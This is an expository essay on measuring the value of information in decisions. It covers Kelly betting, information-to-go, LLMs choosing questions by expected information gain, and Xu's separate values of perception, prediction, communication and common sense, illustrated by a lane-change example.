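The axiom also rules out any loss that makes mistakes about some states worse than mistakes about others in the way the umbrella problem does. If we swap the names "rain" and "no rain" in that problem but leave the table of losses as it is, the forecast is worth 9.5 instead of 7, so the man's loss fails the axiom at the renaming stage. A physicist for whom the possible half-lives are just labels on hypotheses can accept the axiom. For someone with a particular decision to make, accepting it means assuming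 that the differences in stakes Howard cared about don't exist.

For those who accept it, the result extends to an agent that already has another signal $W$. The benefit of adding $X$ is then the conditional mutual information $I(X;Y\mid W)$, the average number of extra bits that $X$ gives about $Y$.

### Kelly's gambler

Log loss can also arise without any axiom. Shannon had shown that, with suitable coding, a noisy channel can carry binary digits at a rate equal to its mutual information, with as few errors as one likes. Engineers had since started to use the same quantity where no coding was involved, for instance in designing radar detectors. John Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, thought this unjustified without further analysis. He looked for a real situation in which the quantity would be meaningful without coding, and found one in a gambler with a private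 wire.

The gambler bets on baseball games between evenly matched teams, at even money. Before each game somebody wires him a tip, which is wrong 10% of the time. He stakes a fraction $f$ of his capital on the tipped team, so a win multiplies his capital by $1+f$ and a loss by $1-f$. Over a long series of bets, the average growth in the logarithm of his capital is

$$G = 0.9\log_2(1+f) + 0.1\log_2(1-f).$$

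Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.9/(1+f) = 0.1/(1-f)$, so $f = 0.8$. He should stake 80% of what he has each time. The growth rate is then

$$G = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53,$$

which is exactly the mutual information between the tip and the result. A growth rate of 1 would double his money with every bet, so at 0.53 it doubles about every 1.9 bets. Other stakes do worse in the long run:

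| Share of capital staked | Growth per bet (bits) | \$100 after nine right tips and one wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | \$1,240 |
| 80% | 0.53 | \$3,967 |
| 95% | 0.43 | \$2,038 |
| 100% | −∞ | \$0 |

Staking everything maximizes his *expected* capital, which grows by 80% a bet. But that average comes from an ever smaller chance of an enormous fortune. After 100 bets, his chance of having any money left would be about 1 in 38,000.

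The result holds for any number of outcomes and, with one proviso, for any odds. Let $\alpha_y$ be what the bookmaker pays per dollar staked on outcome $y$, and suppose that he takes no cut, which means that $\sum_y 1/\alpha_y = 1$. The gambler can then spread all his capital over the outcomes, because bets that cancel out do the same job as holding money back. At even money, for example, putting 90% on one team and 10% on the other is the same as staking 80% and keeping 20%. If he puts a share $a(y\mid x)$ on outcome $y$ after tip $x$, his growth rate is

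$$G = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\log_2\big[a(y\mid x)\,\alpha_y\big] = \sum_y P(y)\log_2\alpha_y \;-\; \sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2\frac{1}{a(y\mid x)}.$$

The last term is the average log loss of a forecaster who announces the shares $a(y\mid x)$ as probabilities. The true distribution minimizes this loss, so the gambler should divide his money according to $P(y\mid x)$ and, as Kelly notes, ignore the posted odds. The term then equals $H(Y\mid X)$, compared with $H(Y)$ without the tip. The term containing the odds is the same either way, so the tip raises his best growth rate by $H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$, the mutual information.

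Someone who could bet on rain on these terms would gain 0.24 bits a day from the umbrella man's forecast, so his capital would grow by an extra factor of about 1.18 a day.

Kelly insisted that the logarithm appears because the gambler reinvests his winnings, not because of how much he enjoys money. Reinvested gains multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums, to which the law of large numbers applies. In an endless series of bets, a gambler who always stakes the share that maximizes the expected logarithm of his capital will, with probability one, overtake anyone who always stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead.

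The result depends on the gambler being able to reinvest his winnings. Kelly imagines that the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest what he wins. He should then put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. At even money, a tip that is wrong 10% of the time is worth 80 cents a week to him, and calculating this value doesn't involve a logarithm. If the track takes a cut, the growth rate no longer has such a simple expression in bits. Kelly thought that his theory might also apply to other investments, provided the investor can reinvest profits and vary the amount placed on each possibility.

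### How many bits a decision needs

Bits can also measure the burden that using information places on an agent. In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani observe that processing information takes a lot of a living thing's resources. An animal may do better with a rough rule that needs little information than with a perfect policy that needs a lot. They therefore look for the minimum information about the state that an agent must use in choosing its actions to reach a given level of reward.

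The umbrella man's forecast has three values and an entropy of 1.46 bits. To act as well as possible, he needs to know only whether the forecast is "rainy", which it is a quarter of the time. Knowing this takes 0.81 bits and lowers his risk from 30 to 23. He could also take the umbrella after only half of the rainy forecasts, chosen at random. His actions would then contain 0.29 bits of information about the forecast and his risk would be 26.5, so he would get half of the benefit with little more than a third of the bits.

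Tishby and Polani note that this quantity differs from Howard's value of information. Howard calculates how much a signal improves the outcome, while they calculate the fewest bits needed to achieve a desired outcome.

Most agents make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Tishby and Polani compare such a series to a code. In a maze, one can replace every junction with a roundabout, where the agent either takes each exit or carries on. The route is then a string of yes-or-no decisions, and the length of the shortest string that leads to the goal is the complexity of the task. For uncertain environments they generalize this to *information-to-go*, the average number of bits needed to specify the agent's future states and actions, relative to what it could assume beforehand. Some of this information comes from the agent's choices and the rest from the environment's responses.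 Information-to-go satisfies the same kind of step-by-step equation as expected future reward, so an algorithm can trade one off against the other.

An agent can generally ignore much of what it could learn about the future, because only some of it affects the reward. Kelly's gambler is an exception, since every bit of information about the result makes him richer. Tishby and Polani find another exception in what they call perfectly adapted environments, where the probability of moving to a state rises exponentially with its reward.

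### Choosing questions by expected information gain

Lindley's measure now has a practical use in AI systems that ask questions. Large language models can usually produce a sensible question, but they are worse at adapting their questions to earlier answers. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) combined an existing model with a calculation of expected information gain and tested it on Twenty Questions, a game in which a player tries to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions.

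At each turn, the language model lists things that the answer might be, and the program throws out any that conflict with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions. For each question and each remaining candidate, it estimates the probability of a "yes". The program calculates the gain from these estimates by using the symmetry of mutual information:

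$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

Here $Y$ is the hidden thing and $X$ the answer. A good question is one whose answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if one knew the hidden thing. The paper illustrates this with a game about celebrities, in which the program already knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the person were known | Expected gain (bits) |
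|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Nobody can predict the answer to the question about metal, and knowing who the man was would barely help, so asking it wastes a turn.

Choudhury and colleagues tried six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things. On average, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over simply asking the model for a good question. They also removed parts of the method one at a time. For the model Mistral Large, playing with celebrities, the success rates were:

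| How the program chose its questions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model simply asks | 19% |
| The model reasons in writing before it asks | 42% |
| Full method, but the model judges which question is most informative | 36% |
| Full method, without discarding inconsistent candidates | 31% |
| Full method, using only the uncertainty about the answer | 68% |
| Full method | 91% |

In the third row, the model saw the same candidate questions and only had to pick the best, so the difference came from calculating the gain. In a second task, the program asked simulated users five questions about their taste in films and then recommended some. The method also helped there, but by less.

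The calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities that go into it. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) found that BED-LLM gave only a modest improvement with a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, and took about 40 minutes per game. They then trained the small model to ask good questions by rewarding it for expected information gain, which they calculated from a fixed list of animals and the answers of a larger model, GPT-5. The trained model played better than BED-LLM in most categories and took 39 seconds per game.

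A version trained on guessing diseases also did better at questioning simulated patients. In medical specialties it hadn't trained on, its questions led to the right diagnosis in 90.2% of cases, against 84.8% before training. The difference is five patients out of 92, so it is encouraging at most. But when the list of animals contained only mammals, the question "Is it a mammal?" had an expected gain of about zero, and the model trained on that list became worse than the untrained one at finding animals that weren't mammals.

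Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, isolated the effect of the rule. They trained copies of one small language model, each to imitate one of two programs. Both programs updated their beliefs in the same way, but one asked the question with the highest expected gain and the other asked at random. The task was to work out three hidden logic circuits from 18 queries. The copy trained on the first program succeeded 92% of the time, and the other 50%. The rule also led to better results in recommending films and guessing words, though in this study the skill didn't carry over to a kind of task the model hadn't trained on.

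In Twenty Questions and the circuit task, the agent wins by identifying $Y$ completely, and no value of $Y$ matters more than another. This is close to the situation Lindley had in mind. Even there, the usual rule counts only the bits from the next answer and ignores how that answer could help the agent choose later questions. Kriz and colleagues built a diagnosis task in which one piece of context reveals nothing about the disease by itself but shows which later question is worth asking. A model rewarded for the information gained over two steps learned to get the context first, and it identified the disease far more often than a model rewarded for one step.

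## The view that perception, prediction, communication and common sense have separate values

Howard would assign a single value to everything the driver learns by watching the truck. Engineers building a self-driving car need separate values for the camera that detects brake lights, the program that works out what hidden vehicles are likely to do, and the radio link to other cars. Each part has its own budget, and money spent on one may do more good than money spent on another. Xu, who works at the Honda Research Institute in the United States, defines separate values for perception, prediction and communication, and another for common sense, the background knowledge that prediction relies on.

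In Xu's example, the truck's brake lights matter to the driver in two ways. They give her a reason to move left, since she gains from moving only if the truck is braking, and they are also a sign that a hidden car may be cutting in. The weather forecast matters to the umbrella man only as a clue, because it has no direct effect on his loss. The classical theory mostly deals with cases like his, where the loss depends on the unobserved state and the action. Xu's loss, $\ell(x,y,u)$, also depends on the observable state. One can then ask what an agent gains by reacting to the direct consequences of what it sees while ignoring what its observations imply about everything else.

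Other problems have the same form. An error in estimating where a pedestrian is heading matters more if the car is moving fast. The car can measure its own speed, so speed belongs in $X$. In a game, $X$ can include both players' visible positions, and $Y$ is the opponent's next move.

### Five agents facing the same decision

Xu's definitions compare five agents that face the same decision and differ only in what they know and use:

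| Agent | What it sees | Its choice | What the choice minimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-only | Nothing | $\bar u$ | $\sum_{x,y} P(x)P(y)\,\ell(x,y,u)$ |
| Common-sense | Nothing | $u^*$ | $\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\ell(x,y,u)$ |
| Perceiving | $X$ | $\bar\psi(x)$ | $\sum_y P(y)\,\ell(x,y,u)$ |
| Predicting | $X$ | $\psi^*(x)$ | $\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y,u)$ |
| Fully informed | $X$ and $Y$ | $\psi^{**}(x,y)$ | $\ell(x,y,u)$ |

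The marginals-only agent knows how often the truck brakes and how often a hidden car cuts in, but it multiplies the two probabilities as if the events were independent. It sees neither event, so it has to pick one action for every occasion. The common-sense agent also sees neither event and has to pick one action, but it knows how often each combination of events occurs.

The perceiving agent sees $X$ and accounts for its direct effect on the loss, but still uses the marginal probabilities of $Y$. The predicting agent uses the conditional probabilities of $Y$ given $X$ instead. The fully informed agent sees $X$ and receives a message that reveals $Y$, so it can look up the best action in the table of losses without using probabilities.

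Some of these agents have false beliefs, but Xu scores all of them by the true joint distribution. For the perceiving agent, for example, the risk is

$$R_{\text{see}} = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\ell\big(x,y,\bar\psi(x)\big).$$

Write $R_{\text{marginals}}$, $R_{\text{joint}}$, $R_{\text{predict}}$ and $R_{\text{full}}$ for the other four risks, in the obvious way. Each value is the difference between one agent's risk and the next:

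$$\begin{aligned}
\text{common sense} &= R_{\text{marginals}} - R_{\text{joint}}\\
\text{perception alone} &= R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{see}}\\
\text{prediction} &= R_{\text{see}} - R_{\text{predict}}\\
\text{communication} &= R_{\text{predict}} - R_{\text{full}}
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the four values cancels the intermediate risks, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total is $R_{\text{marginals}} - R_{\text{full}}$, the difference in risk between the agent with the least information and the agent that knows everything. Similarly, the values of perception alone and prediction add up to $R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{predict}}$, which Xu calls the value of perception together with prediction.

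Adding up is a weak property, since any chain of differences has it. DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* proved that the classical values of two successive observations also add up on average, whatever the decision. Earlier writers, including Lindley, had thought this property was distinctive of the logarithmic measure.

### The lane change, step by step

The driver's decision is a convenient test because the numbers are easy to check by hand. The truck brakes on 10 of 100 occasions. The hidden car keeps its lane on 4 of those 10 and cuts in on the other 6. Staying in lane always has loss 0. Moving left has loss −1 on the 4 occasions when the truck brakes and the hidden car keeps its lane, and loss 1 on the other 96.

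The marginals-only driver thinks the good combination has probability 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085, so she calculates the expected loss of moving left as −0.085 + 0.915 = 0.83. She stays in her lane, and her risk is 0.

The common-sense driver knows that the good combination has probability 0.04. Her expected loss from moving left is −0.04 + 0.96 = 0.92, so she stays too. Her estimate is more accurate, but it leads to the same action, so common sense is worth 0 − 0 = 0 here.

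The perceiving driver looks at the truck. If it isn't braking, moving left is sure to have loss 1, and she stays. If it is braking, she still gives a hidden car only a 15% chance of cutting in, so moving left appears to have an expected loss of

$$0.85 \times (-1) + 0.15 \times 1 = -0.70,$$

and she moves. In reality the car cuts in on 6 of the 10 occasions when the truck brakes. Her risk is 0.04 × (−1) + 0.06 × 1 = 0.02, and the value of perception alone is 0 − 0.02 = −0.02.

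The predicting driver sees the same brake lights and raises the chance of a car cutting in to 60%. Moving left would then have an expected loss of 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so she stays. She also stays when the truck isn't braking, so her risk is 0 and prediction is worth 0.02.

The fully informed driver moves left only when the truck is braking and the hidden car has sent a message that it is staying in its lane. This happens 4 times in 100, so her risk is −0.04 and communication is worth 0.04.

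| Driver | What she does | Risk | Value of the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-only | Always stays | 0 | – |
| Common-sense | Always stays | 0 | Common sense: 0 |
| Perceiving | Moves left if the truck brakes | 0.02 | Perception alone: −0.02 |
| Predicting | Always stays | 0 | Prediction: 0.02 |
| Fully informed | Moves left if the truck brakes and the hidden car keeps its lane | −0.04 | Communication: 0.04 |

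Xu gives the risks of the common-sense and perceiving drivers, and the other drivers' risks can be calculated from the same tables. The predicting driver behaves exactly like a driver who never looked. Perception and prediction together have no value on this road, and the entire gain of 0.04 comes from the message.

The car still needs a camera as well as a radio. Suppose that the message arrives but the driver can't see the truck. If she hears that the hidden car is keeping its lane, the chance that the truck is braking is 0.04/0.85, or less than 5%. Moving left still isn't worth the risk, so she stays, and the message is worth nothing. If she then looks at the truck as well, looking is worth the full 0.04. Neither source helps without the other, so under these definitions whichever comes last has all the value. Xu's order, in which the agent looks first and then receives the message, is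 natural for a car whose own sensors are always running. But the resulting value of communication applies to an agent that already sees and predicts.

### Which values can be negative

Common sense, prediction and communication can never have negative value. The proofs all use the idea behind Good's theorem, that an agent that picks the best option according to the true probabilities can't do worse than another agent whose choice it could have copied.

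- The common-sense agent picks the action with the lowest true expected loss. The marginals-only agent's action $\bar u$ is one of those it could have picked, so $R_{\text{joint}} \le R_{\text{marginals}}$.
- The predicting agent picks the best action for each $x$ by the true conditional probabilities. Its policy therefore has the lowest true expected loss of all policies that depend on $X$, including the perceiving agent's, so $R_{\text{predict}} \le R_{\text{see}}$.
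- The fully informed agent could ignore $Y$ and follow the predicting agent's policy, so $R_{\text{full}} \le R_{\text{predict}}$.

Perception together with prediction can't have negative value either, because the predicting agent could ignore $X$ and always take the common-sense agent's action $u^*$.

The argument fails for perception alone. The perceiving agent could also take $u^*$ on every occasion, and it has more policies to choose from than the common-sense agent. But it ranks these policies by the product of the marginals, so it may reject $u^*$ for a policy that only looks better. The perceiving driver believes that moving left whenever the truck brakes has an expected loss of 0.10 × (−0.70) = −0.07 per occasion, when the true figure is +0.02. She therefore rejects the better policy of always staying in her lane. Xu concludes that caution may be safer than reacting to what one can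 see while ignoring what it implies.

None of this can happen if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, because the product of the marginals is then the true joint distribution and the perceiving agent ranks its policies correctly. In that case, common sense and prediction are worth nothing, and perception alone is worth zero or more.

### One kind of knowledge, used at two moments

The first four agents in the sequence differ in two respects: whether they see $X$, and whether they use the dependence between $X$ and $Y$. Their risks for the lane change therefore fit into a two-by-two table:

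| | Treats $X$ and $Y$ as independent | Uses the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't see $X$ | Marginals-only: 0 | Common-sense: 0 |
| Sees $X$ | Perceiving: 0.02 | Predicting: 0 |

Moving from the left column to the right adds knowledge of the dependence. Xu calls the value of this knowledge common sense when the agent has not yet seen $X$ (top row) and prediction when it has (bottom row).

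Moving down a column of the table adds the sight of $X$. The value of perception alone instead compares the top right of the table with the bottom left, so the agent gains a view of the truck but stops using what it knew about trucks and hidden cars. This exchange doesn't fully explain the negative value in the lane change, because moving down the left column also raises the risk from 0 to 0.02, which means that looking makes even a driver who never knew about the dependence worse off. In general, the value of a step down the left column is the sum of the values of common sense and perception alone, and it can have either sign. The value of a step down the right column is that of perception together with prediction, which is never negative.

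A single formula covers both rows. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, generalized the Kullback-Leibler divergence to any loss. If the true distribution of some state $Z$ is $p$ and an agent acts on $q$, the divergence is the extra loss that results:

$$D_\ell(p,q) = \sum_z p(z)\,\big[\ell(z,u_q) - \ell(z,u_p)\big],$$

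where $u_q$ and $u_p$ are the best actions under each distribution. Frankel and Kamenica use the same expression for the value of a piece of news that moves a belief from $q$ to $p$. Xu shows that the value of common sense is the divergence of the true joint distribution from the product of the marginals. For prediction, one fixes $x$, takes the divergence of $P(Y\mid x)$ from $P(Y)$, and averages over $x$. When the truck brakes, the perceiving driver's move costs her 0.2 more than staying would, and when it doesn't brake her mistaken belief costs her nothing. The truck brakes a tenth of the time, so the average is 0.02 again.

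Common sense can be worth a good deal in other decisions, even on the same road and with the same probabilities. Suppose the driver wants to stay in her lane beside the truck but worries that it will swerve toward her if it brakes for a car cutting in. Staying beside it has loss 1 if the truck brakes and the hidden car cuts in, and loss 0 otherwise. Dropping back always has loss 0.03 because it wastes time.

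- The marginals-only driver puts the chance of the dangerous combination at 0.015, which is less than 0.03, so she stays where she is. The true chance is 0.06, and so is her risk.
- The common-sense driver knows this and always drops back, which gives her a risk of 0.03.
- The perceiving driver drops back only when the truck brakes. Her risk is 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003.
- The predicting driver does the same, for the same risk.
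- The fully informed driver drops back only when the truck brakes and the hidden car cuts in. Her risk is 0.06 × 0.03 = 0.0018.

Common sense is now worth 0.03, perception alone 0.027, prediction nothing, and communication 0.0012. Knowing how trucks and hidden cars are connected helps a driver who can't see the truck, but adds nothing once she can. In the lane change, this knowledge helped only when she could see the truck. The brake lights carry the same 0.09 bits about the hidden car in both cases.

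The value of such knowledge is limited. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (Xu, 2020) bounds the loss an agent adds by following the best policy for a distribution other than the true one. The bound uses the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the agent misjudges the expected loss of both the policy it follows and the policy it should have followed by at most this distance. Its mistake therefore adds at most twice the distance to its expected loss.

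For the truck and the hidden car, assuming independence causes the largest error in the probability that the truck brakes and the car cuts in, or that neither happens. The true probability is 0.87, and assuming independence gives 0.78. The distance is 0.09, so neither common sense nor prediction can be worth more than 0.18 to the driver deciding whether to drop back. Their actual values are 0.03 and 0. When two things are almost independent, the limit is close to zero, and an engineer could safely leave out the dependence unless the losses were very large.

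### When the loss depends on only one part of the state

The classical value of information is a special case of Xu's framework. Suppose that the loss depends on $Y$ and the action but not directly on $X$, so that we can write it as $\ell(y,u)$. For any action chosen without looking,

$$\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\ell(y,u) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ell(y,u) = \sum_{x,y} P(x)P(y)\,\ell(y,u).$$

The common-sense agent minimizes the left side, and the marginals-only agent minimizes the right side. The two sides are equal for every action, so the agents have the same risk and common sense has no value.

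The perceiving agent minimizes $\sum_y P(y)\,\ell(y,u)$, which is the expression in the middle. It doesn't contain $x$, so this agent takes the same action whatever it sees, and it is the action that the other two take. Perception alone is therefore worth nothing either. All the value of seeing $X$ belongs to prediction:

$$R_{\text{see}} - R_{\text{predict}} = \min_u \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,u)] - \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min_u \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,u)\mid X]\big].$$

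This is the expected value of sample information from Raiffa and Schlaifer's textbook.

For example, in the umbrella man's decision, the first three agents have a risk of 30, the predicting agent 23 and the fully informed agent 9. Common sense and perception alone are worth 0, prediction is worth 7, and communication is worth 14. The total of 21 is the value of perfect information. A man who hears the forecast but doesn't revise his estimate of the chance of rain neither gains nor loses by hearing it.

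That last point explains why the older theory did not need to separate perception from prediction. When $X$ matters only as a clue, an agent that ignores what it implies has no reason to react to it. The perceiving driver gets into trouble because brake lights also give her a direct reason to move.

Here too, the value credited to each source depends on which comes first. If the umbrella man learned the actual weather first, that would be worth 21, and the forecast would then add nothing. His two sources can replace each other, whereas the driver with the radio needs both of hers.

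In the opposite special case, the loss depends on $X$ and the action but not on $Y$, as when the driver cares only about not hitting the truck. The perceiving, predicting and fully informed agents then all choose the same action, so common sense, prediction and communication have no value. Perception has all the value, which can't be negative.

The value of communication has a forerunner in machine learning. A program that learns from examples isn't given the parameters of the process that produced them. *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) describes a measure that Xu and Maxim Raginsky had introduced for this situation, the *minimum excess risk*. It is the gap between the lowest expected error the program can achieve with the examples alone and the lowest it could achieve if it were also given the parameters. This gap is the value of communication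 if we treat the examples as the observable state and the parameters as the unobserved one. The program might still make errors when given the parameters, because they determine only the probability of each outcome.

### What happens when two actions tie

The definitions refer to "the" best action, but an agent may believe that several actions are tied for best. These actions all have the same true expected loss if the agent's beliefs are correct, but their true expected losses may differ if its beliefs are wrong.

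Suppose that hidden cars cut in half the time overall, but still 60% of the time when the truck brakes. A perceiving driver who sees brake lights calculates that moving left has an expected loss of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, the same as staying. If she stays, her risk is 0, and perception alone and prediction are each worth 0. If she moves, her risk is 0.02, perception alone is worth −0.02 and prediction is worth 0.02. The sum of the two values is the same in both cases because it depends only on agents that use the true probabilities.

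Grünwald and Dawid discuss such ties for an agent that has to guess the state and loses 1 if it is wrong. When two states are equally probable and no other is more probable, guessing either one is a best action, but their losses differ if either of those states is the true one. DeGroot notes in *Changes in Utility as Information* that the value of an observation needs a convention when the best decision isn't unique. Xu's definitions need one too. Even the result that perception alone is worth nothing when the loss ignores $X$ assumes that the perceiving agent breaks ties the same way whatever it sees. An agent that used the forecast to choose between two equally attractive actions could gain or lose by it.

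Exact ties are rare with realistic numbers, so this gap is small. Near-ties are more common, and in a near-tie a slight change in an agent's wrong beliefs can change its action and shift value between perception and prediction.

### What the framework assumes

The agent makes a single decision, after it has made all its observations and received any message. A real driver who notices brake lights can wait a second and look again, and part of the value of her first look may be that it leads her to wait. Xu leaves sequences of decisions to future work.

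The definitions treat every operation as free and measure only how much it lowers the risk. Each value is therefore the most an agent should pay for the operation at that point in the sequence. A radio link that costs the equivalent of 0.05 per occasion isn't worth having on this road, even for a driver who sees and predicts perfectly.

The message is true and complete, so the fully informed agent receives $Y$ itself and acts on it without question. If the hidden car sometimes sent the wrong message, or sent only a message that it *might* change lanes, the driver would have to treat the message as one more observation to predict from, and it would be worth at most 0.04 to her.

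The hidden car doesn't react to the driver, so the joint distribution is the same whether she stays or moves. This assumption is hard to accept on a real road, where a car about to cut in may hold back when it sees another car coming over. Xu includes games among the applications, but in this framework the other player's move can depend only on what has already happened, not on the action the agent is about to take.

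Finally, calculating these values requires knowing the joint distribution, even when the agent being evaluated ignores it. The perceiving driver can't tell from her own beliefs that looking is worth −0.02, because she estimates that it is worth 0.07. An engineer who knows the true probabilities and the losses can calculate all four values before the car observes anything.

The results can be very sensitive to those probabilities. Suppose that, of the 10 occasions in 100 when the truck brakes, the hidden car keeps its lane on 6 and cuts in on 4, instead of the reverse. The perceiving driver still moves left whenever the truck brakes, but her risk is now −0.02. Perception alone is worth +0.02, prediction is worth nothing, and communication is still worth 0.04. A shift of two occasions in 100 changes the sign of the value of perception alone, and an engineer would need a lot of data on braking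 trucks and hidden cars to rule out an error that small.

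## Whether bits measure what information is worth in a decision

The truck's brake lights carry 0.09 bits about the hidden car, yet looking at them and predicting from them doesn't lower the driver's risk. One could attribute this to her unusual losses, since bits and losses agree exactly in another decision, for which Xu works out every value.

### When the decision is a forecast

Suppose that the driver, instead of steering, has to announce a probability for each combination of what the truck and the hidden car might do. Her action is then a joint distribution $u(x,y)$, and her loss is $-\log_2 u(x,y)$, the log loss for the combination that occurs. Each of Xu's five agents does best, by its own lights, to announce what it believes:

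| Agent | Forecast of the pair | Risk | Risk on this road (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-only | $P(x)P(y)$ | $H(X)+H(Y)$ | 1.08 |
| Common-sense | $P(x,y)$ | $H(X,Y)$ | 0.99 |
| Perceiving | The $x$ it saw, for certain, and $P(y)$ | $H(Y)$ | 0.61 |
| Predicting | The $x$ it saw, for certain, and $P(y\mid x)$ | $H(Y\mid X)$ | 0.52 |
| Fully informed | The actual pair, for certain | 0 | 0 |

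The marginals-only agent pays the sum of two entropies because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. An agent that has seen the truck gives the truck's behavior a probability of 1, so that half of the forecast costs it nothing. Subtracting each risk from the one above it gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{common sense} &= H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y) = I(X;Y)\\
\text{perception alone} &= H(X,Y)-H(Y) = H(X\mid Y)\\
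\text{prediction} &= H(Y)-H(Y\mid X) = I(X;Y)\\
\text{communication} &= H(Y\mid X)-0 = H(Y\mid X)
\end{aligned}$$

The value in the second line is a gain minus a loss, which is why it equals $H(X\mid Y)$ even though the perceiving agent never sees $Y$. The agent saves $H(X)$, or 0.47 bits, by seeing the truck. By treating the car as independent, it loses the $I(X;Y)$, or 0.09 bits, that the common-sense agent was getting from the dependence. The difference is 0.38 bits.

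Perception together with prediction is worth $H(X,Y)-H(Y\mid X)=H(X)$, or 0.47 bits. Lindley would have valued the truck at $I(X;Y)$, the 0.09 bits it gives about the car. The values differ because this game also rewards the agent for "forecasting" the truck, which it has just watched. If the agent has to forecast only $Y$, common sense and perception alone are worth nothing, as in the umbrella problem, and perception together with prediction is worth $H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=I(X;Y)$. The value of seeing the truck therefore depends on what the agent has to forecast.

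### Shapes that every loss shares with entropy

Xu also finds a likeness that doesn't depend on log loss. Three propositions describe how the values change when the probabilities do, and they hold for any loss. They all rest on the fact that gave DeGroot's uncertainty functions their shape: a minimum of functions that are linear in the probabilities is concave. For a mixture of two distributions $p$ and $q$ in the proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$,

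$$\min_u\big\{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_p[\ell(u)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(u)]\big\}\;\ge\;\lambda\min_u\mathbb{E}_p[\ell(u)]+(1-\lambda)\min_u\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(u)],$$

because a single action for the mixture can't beat the best action for each part.

The first proposition is that the value of perception together with prediction is concave in $P(X)$ when $P(Y\mid X)$ is fixed. The common-sense agent chooses one action for all occasions, so its risk is concave in $P(X)$. The predicting agent chooses an action for each $x$, so changing $P(X)$ only changes the weights in its average risk, which is therefore linear. The value is the first risk minus the second, and subtracting a linear function from a concave one leaves it concave.

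In the example of the driver deciding whether to drop back from the truck, suppose the truck brakes with probability $b$ and, as before, the hidden car cuts in on 60% of those occasions. Without looking, her risk is the smaller of $0.6b$ and 0.03. If she looks and predicts, her risk is $0.03b$. The value of looking is the difference between these risks, which rises from zero at $b=0$ to a maximum of 0.0285 at $b=5\%$, then falls to zero at $b=100\%$. The entropy of whether the truck brakes also rises and then falls, but it peaks at $b=50\%$, where looking reduces her risk by only 0.015.

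According to the second proposition, the value of communication is concave in $P(Y\mid X)$ for a fixed $P(X)$, and linear in $P(X)$ for a fixed $P(Y\mid X)$. Both properties follow from the predicting agent's risk, since the fully informed agent's risk is an average of the smallest loss in each state. In the lane change, if the hidden car cuts in with probability $c$ when the truck brakes, the message is worth the smaller of $c$ and $1-c$ per braking truck. This time the value peaks at $c = 50\%$, where the entropy also peaks.

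The third proposition fixes both marginals and varies only the dependence between $X$ and $Y$. The values of common sense and prediction are then convex. The marginals-only and perceiving agents ignore the dependence, so their actions don't change and their risks are linear. Each value is one of these linear risks minus a concave risk, which makes it convex. Mutual information is convex even when only $P(X)$ is fixed.

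Because of convexity, knowledge loses value quickly when it holds in only some cases. Suppose that trucks and hidden cars are connected as in Xu's table on half of all roads and independent on the other half, and the driver can't tell which kind of road she is on. For the decision about dropping back, the value of common sense falls from 0.03 to 0.0075, a quarter of what it was. The mutual information falls by a similar proportion, from 0.091 to 0.025 bits.

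These parallels hold for every loss, so they can't show that bits are a better measure than variance or the chance of a wrong guess. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, define information as the fall in risk when an agent moves from one state of knowledge to another. They find that other familiar properties, including the chain rule, non-negativity and the link with divergence, also hold for any loss.

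### The lane change in both units

The shapes agree, then, but an engineer choosing between a camera and a radio needs the numbers. For the lane change they are:

| Operation | Value in loss | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0 | 0.09 |
| Perception alone | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Prediction | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Perception together with prediction | 0 | 0.47 |
| Communication | 0.04 | 0.52 |

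Communication ranks first in both columns, but they otherwise have little in common. Common sense and prediction have the same number of bits by definition, but prediction is worth more when measured by loss. In the decision about dropping back, common sense is worth more, although the bits are the same.

The truck does change the driver's beliefs about the hidden car, but she should stay in her lane whatever it does.

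The gap is widest for perception alone, because its value to the decision is negative and the bit measure can't show that. Conditional entropy is never negative, so by that measure seeing more never hurts, even for an agent that ignores the implications of what it sees. An engineer who relied on bits would rate the camera without a prediction program at 0.38 and miss that it makes this driver less safe.

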